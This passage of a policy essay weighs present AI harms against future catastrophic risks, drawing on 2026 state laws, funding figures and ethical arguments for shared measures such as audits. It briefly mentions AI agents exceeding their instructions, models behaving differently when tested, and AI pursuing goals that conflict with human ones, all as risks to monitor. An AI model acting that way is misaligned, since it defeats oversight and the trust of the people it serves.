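The laws passed in 2026 focused even more on present harms. States had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July, according to Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Fourteen dealt with companion chatbots or similar products. Only Illinois was close to enacting a broad safety law for frontier models, though Connecticut had protected whistleblowers at the companies that develop them.

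State officials do not seem preoccupied with rogue AI either. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by state AI committees with research on how people interact with computers. None of the committees discussed AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, but 48% of the research papers did. Of the committees' reports, 44% discussed misinformation and 27% discussed over-reliance on AI in making decisions, which could be a slow harm.

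Brennen reports that broad rules against algorithmic discrimination, a present harm, almost completely collapsed in 2026, and that Colorado greatly weakened its 2024 law. He thinks pressure from the Trump administration, which has threatened to challenge state AI laws, helped shape what passed that year. That pressure seems a more likely cause of the collapse than competition from frontier AI bills, since few states were considering any.

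If frontier bills crowded out others, the effect should appear in California and New York, the two states that passed frontier laws in 2025. Both also passed laws on companion chatbots that year, before any other state. This counts against a strong form of crowding out, but both states may have unusually active legislatures, and they might have done more about present harms without the frontier bills. Bill counts are also a poor measure of legislators' time, because one long-contested bill can take more time than twenty uncontroversial ones.

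The figures for charitable funding support the priority objection more strongly. The estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to about $550 million in grants for AI safety in 2025, mostly from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The bulletin's forecasts for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion. For comparison, Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) announced a joint programme by several American foundations on AI's effects on work, democracy, education and the arts. The programme's funding is $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year.

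This comparison is crude. Many of the bulletin's figures are guesses, and it counts some grants twice. Humanity AI is only one source of money for work on present harms, and neither figure includes spending by governments, universities or companies.

Even an accurate comparison would not show that one cause had taken money from the other. Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety, so if it had spent less on AI safety, it might have given the money to another of those causes instead of to people fighting biased software. Better evidence would come from funders that had cut their support for work on present harms to pay for work on future risks.

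### Present and future victims

Suppose $10 million could either compensate 1,000 people whose benefits a faulty AI system had wrongly stopped, or fund research to help prevent a disaster that would kill ten million people. On average, the research would save ten lives if it reduced the probability of the disaster by one in a million, but only a tenth of a life if it reduced it by one in 100 million. Nobody can say which figure is closer, whereas an accountant can check that the 1,000 people received their money.

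This uncertainty is a good reason to favour present victims, because help is more likely to reach them. It does not imply that people harmed today matter more than people harmed in ten years. If researchers found a reliable way to prevent the disaster, this argument would be much weaker.

A second argument for putting present victims first is that we can identify them. Someone whose benefits have stopped can ask an official to justify leaving her without money, while a person with a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a disaster has a much weaker complaint. Many people think we should compare such complaints one person at a time, not add them together. But if the disaster happened, the people who died would be specific individuals too. Nobody in 1925 could have named the children whom leaded petrol would harm, but that did not make harming them more acceptable.

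The strongest reason to give present harms priority is that some of them are injustices, though this reason does not apply equally to everyone. A company that wrongly rejected disabled applicants owes them redress, and funding pandemic research does not provide it. The same is true of a government whose software wrongly stopped people's benefits. A foundation that had no part in the harm does not owe the same redress, so it is freer to spend its money where it would do the most good.

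One argument for prioritizing future victims is that a disaster that killed millions could outweigh many smaller harms, even if it were unlikely. But present harms are not always small. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave an average probability of 12.8% that false or misleading information from AI would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if nobody added new safeguards. Such estimates are judgements and may be badly wrong, but anyone who accepts them cannot assume that a harm matters less because it is already happening.

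Irreversibility is also some reason to give priority to future victims, since an applicant wrongly refused a loan can receive compensation later but a person who has died cannot. However, some present harms are just as final, including suicides after conversations with chatbots. It is more useful to ask whether a victim could still get help next year, and some present victims could not.

Advocates of work on future risks also argue that this work is neglected, so an extra dollar should achieve more there. Coefficient Giving points out that philanthropists gave roughly $9 billion to $15 billion to reduce climate risks in 2023, far more than they give to AI safety. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety, so it has an interest in attracting other donors. The argument also gets weaker as funding grows, and it depends on whether useful projects are short of money or of people to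 carry them out.

Neither side's argument accounts well for slow harms. An applicant who never learns that biased software rejected her is a present victim, and so is a worker who is losing a skill without noticing. A policy of helping identifiable victims first would delay help for both, even though they are already being harmed. People who want to put present harms first should therefore also support efforts to find hidden ones.

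All of these arguments allow for spending on both present harms and future risks. A hospital treats the patients it has and also prepares for an epidemic that may never come. Stocking masks may do more good than hiring another nurse if the hospital has enough nurses for its usual patients, but not if it is short of staff.

### Shared and competing measures

Three American law professors, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that regulators do not have to choose between present harms and future risks. They recommend oversight at every stage, from a system's design to changes after its release. Their main example is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This can reveal whether the model gives abusive replies or dangerous information, and how easily people can manipulate it. They also favour making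 developers liable for harm, which would encourage careful testing for all kinds of danger.

They add that once a law on present harms exists, legislators can amend it to deal with new dangers, which is easier than starting again. Fear of catastrophe may also win support for regulation from people who care little about discrimination or privacy. If advocates of regulation quarrel over which harms matter, they could end up with no law at all.

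Several other measures can serve both purposes.

| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against future risks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Compare how a hiring system ranks different groups | Check whether a model could help someone make a weapon |
| Incident reports | Show that a chatbot repeatedly gives bad medical advice | Show that agents are exceeding their instructions |
| Access for researchers | Study whether users become dependent | Study whether models behave differently when tested |

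Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that independent auditing already has support on both sides. But the table shows a limit to what this agreement can achieve. Although one law can give auditors the right to inspect a model for both purposes, much of the work has to be done twice, often by different experts, because an auditor who spends a month looking for knowledge of weapons learns nothing about hiring.

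The two causes are therefore most likely to compete for staff. Suppose a regulator has twelve investigators, all working on biased software, and a new law requires it to review safety reports from the largest AI developers. If the reviews take eight people and the legislature provides no extra money, only four remain to investigate bias. If the legislature pays for eight more people and the regulator can recruit them, all twelve investigators can keep working on bias. Supporters of a frontier law could answer much of the priority objection by including that money in the bill.

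Rules that cover only the largest models can miss harms from smaller systems. The Illinois bill, for instance, would require independent audits from 2028, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, but only for frontier models. It would probably not cover a small company's hiring software or a website that makes fake nudes. A law on hiring software would not cover a powerful model that a laboratory uses only for its own research. Passing one of these laws therefore does not address the other problem, even if both laws use the word "audit".

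Sometimes a measure against one danger makes another worse. Tokson and colleagues see an advantage in the possibility that laws on immediate harms might discourage open-source AI, which regulators find hard to control. Restricting downloadable models could make it harder for criminals to remove the models' safeguards, but it could also deprive independent researchers of models they can study without a company's permission. It could also leave more power with a few large developers, and critics such as Timnit Gebru regard that concentration of power as a present harm. A company that reads users' conversations to catch someone planning an attack intrudes on the privacy of its other users. More staff and money would not remove these conflicts, so legislators would have to decide how much of one harm to accept to reduce the other.
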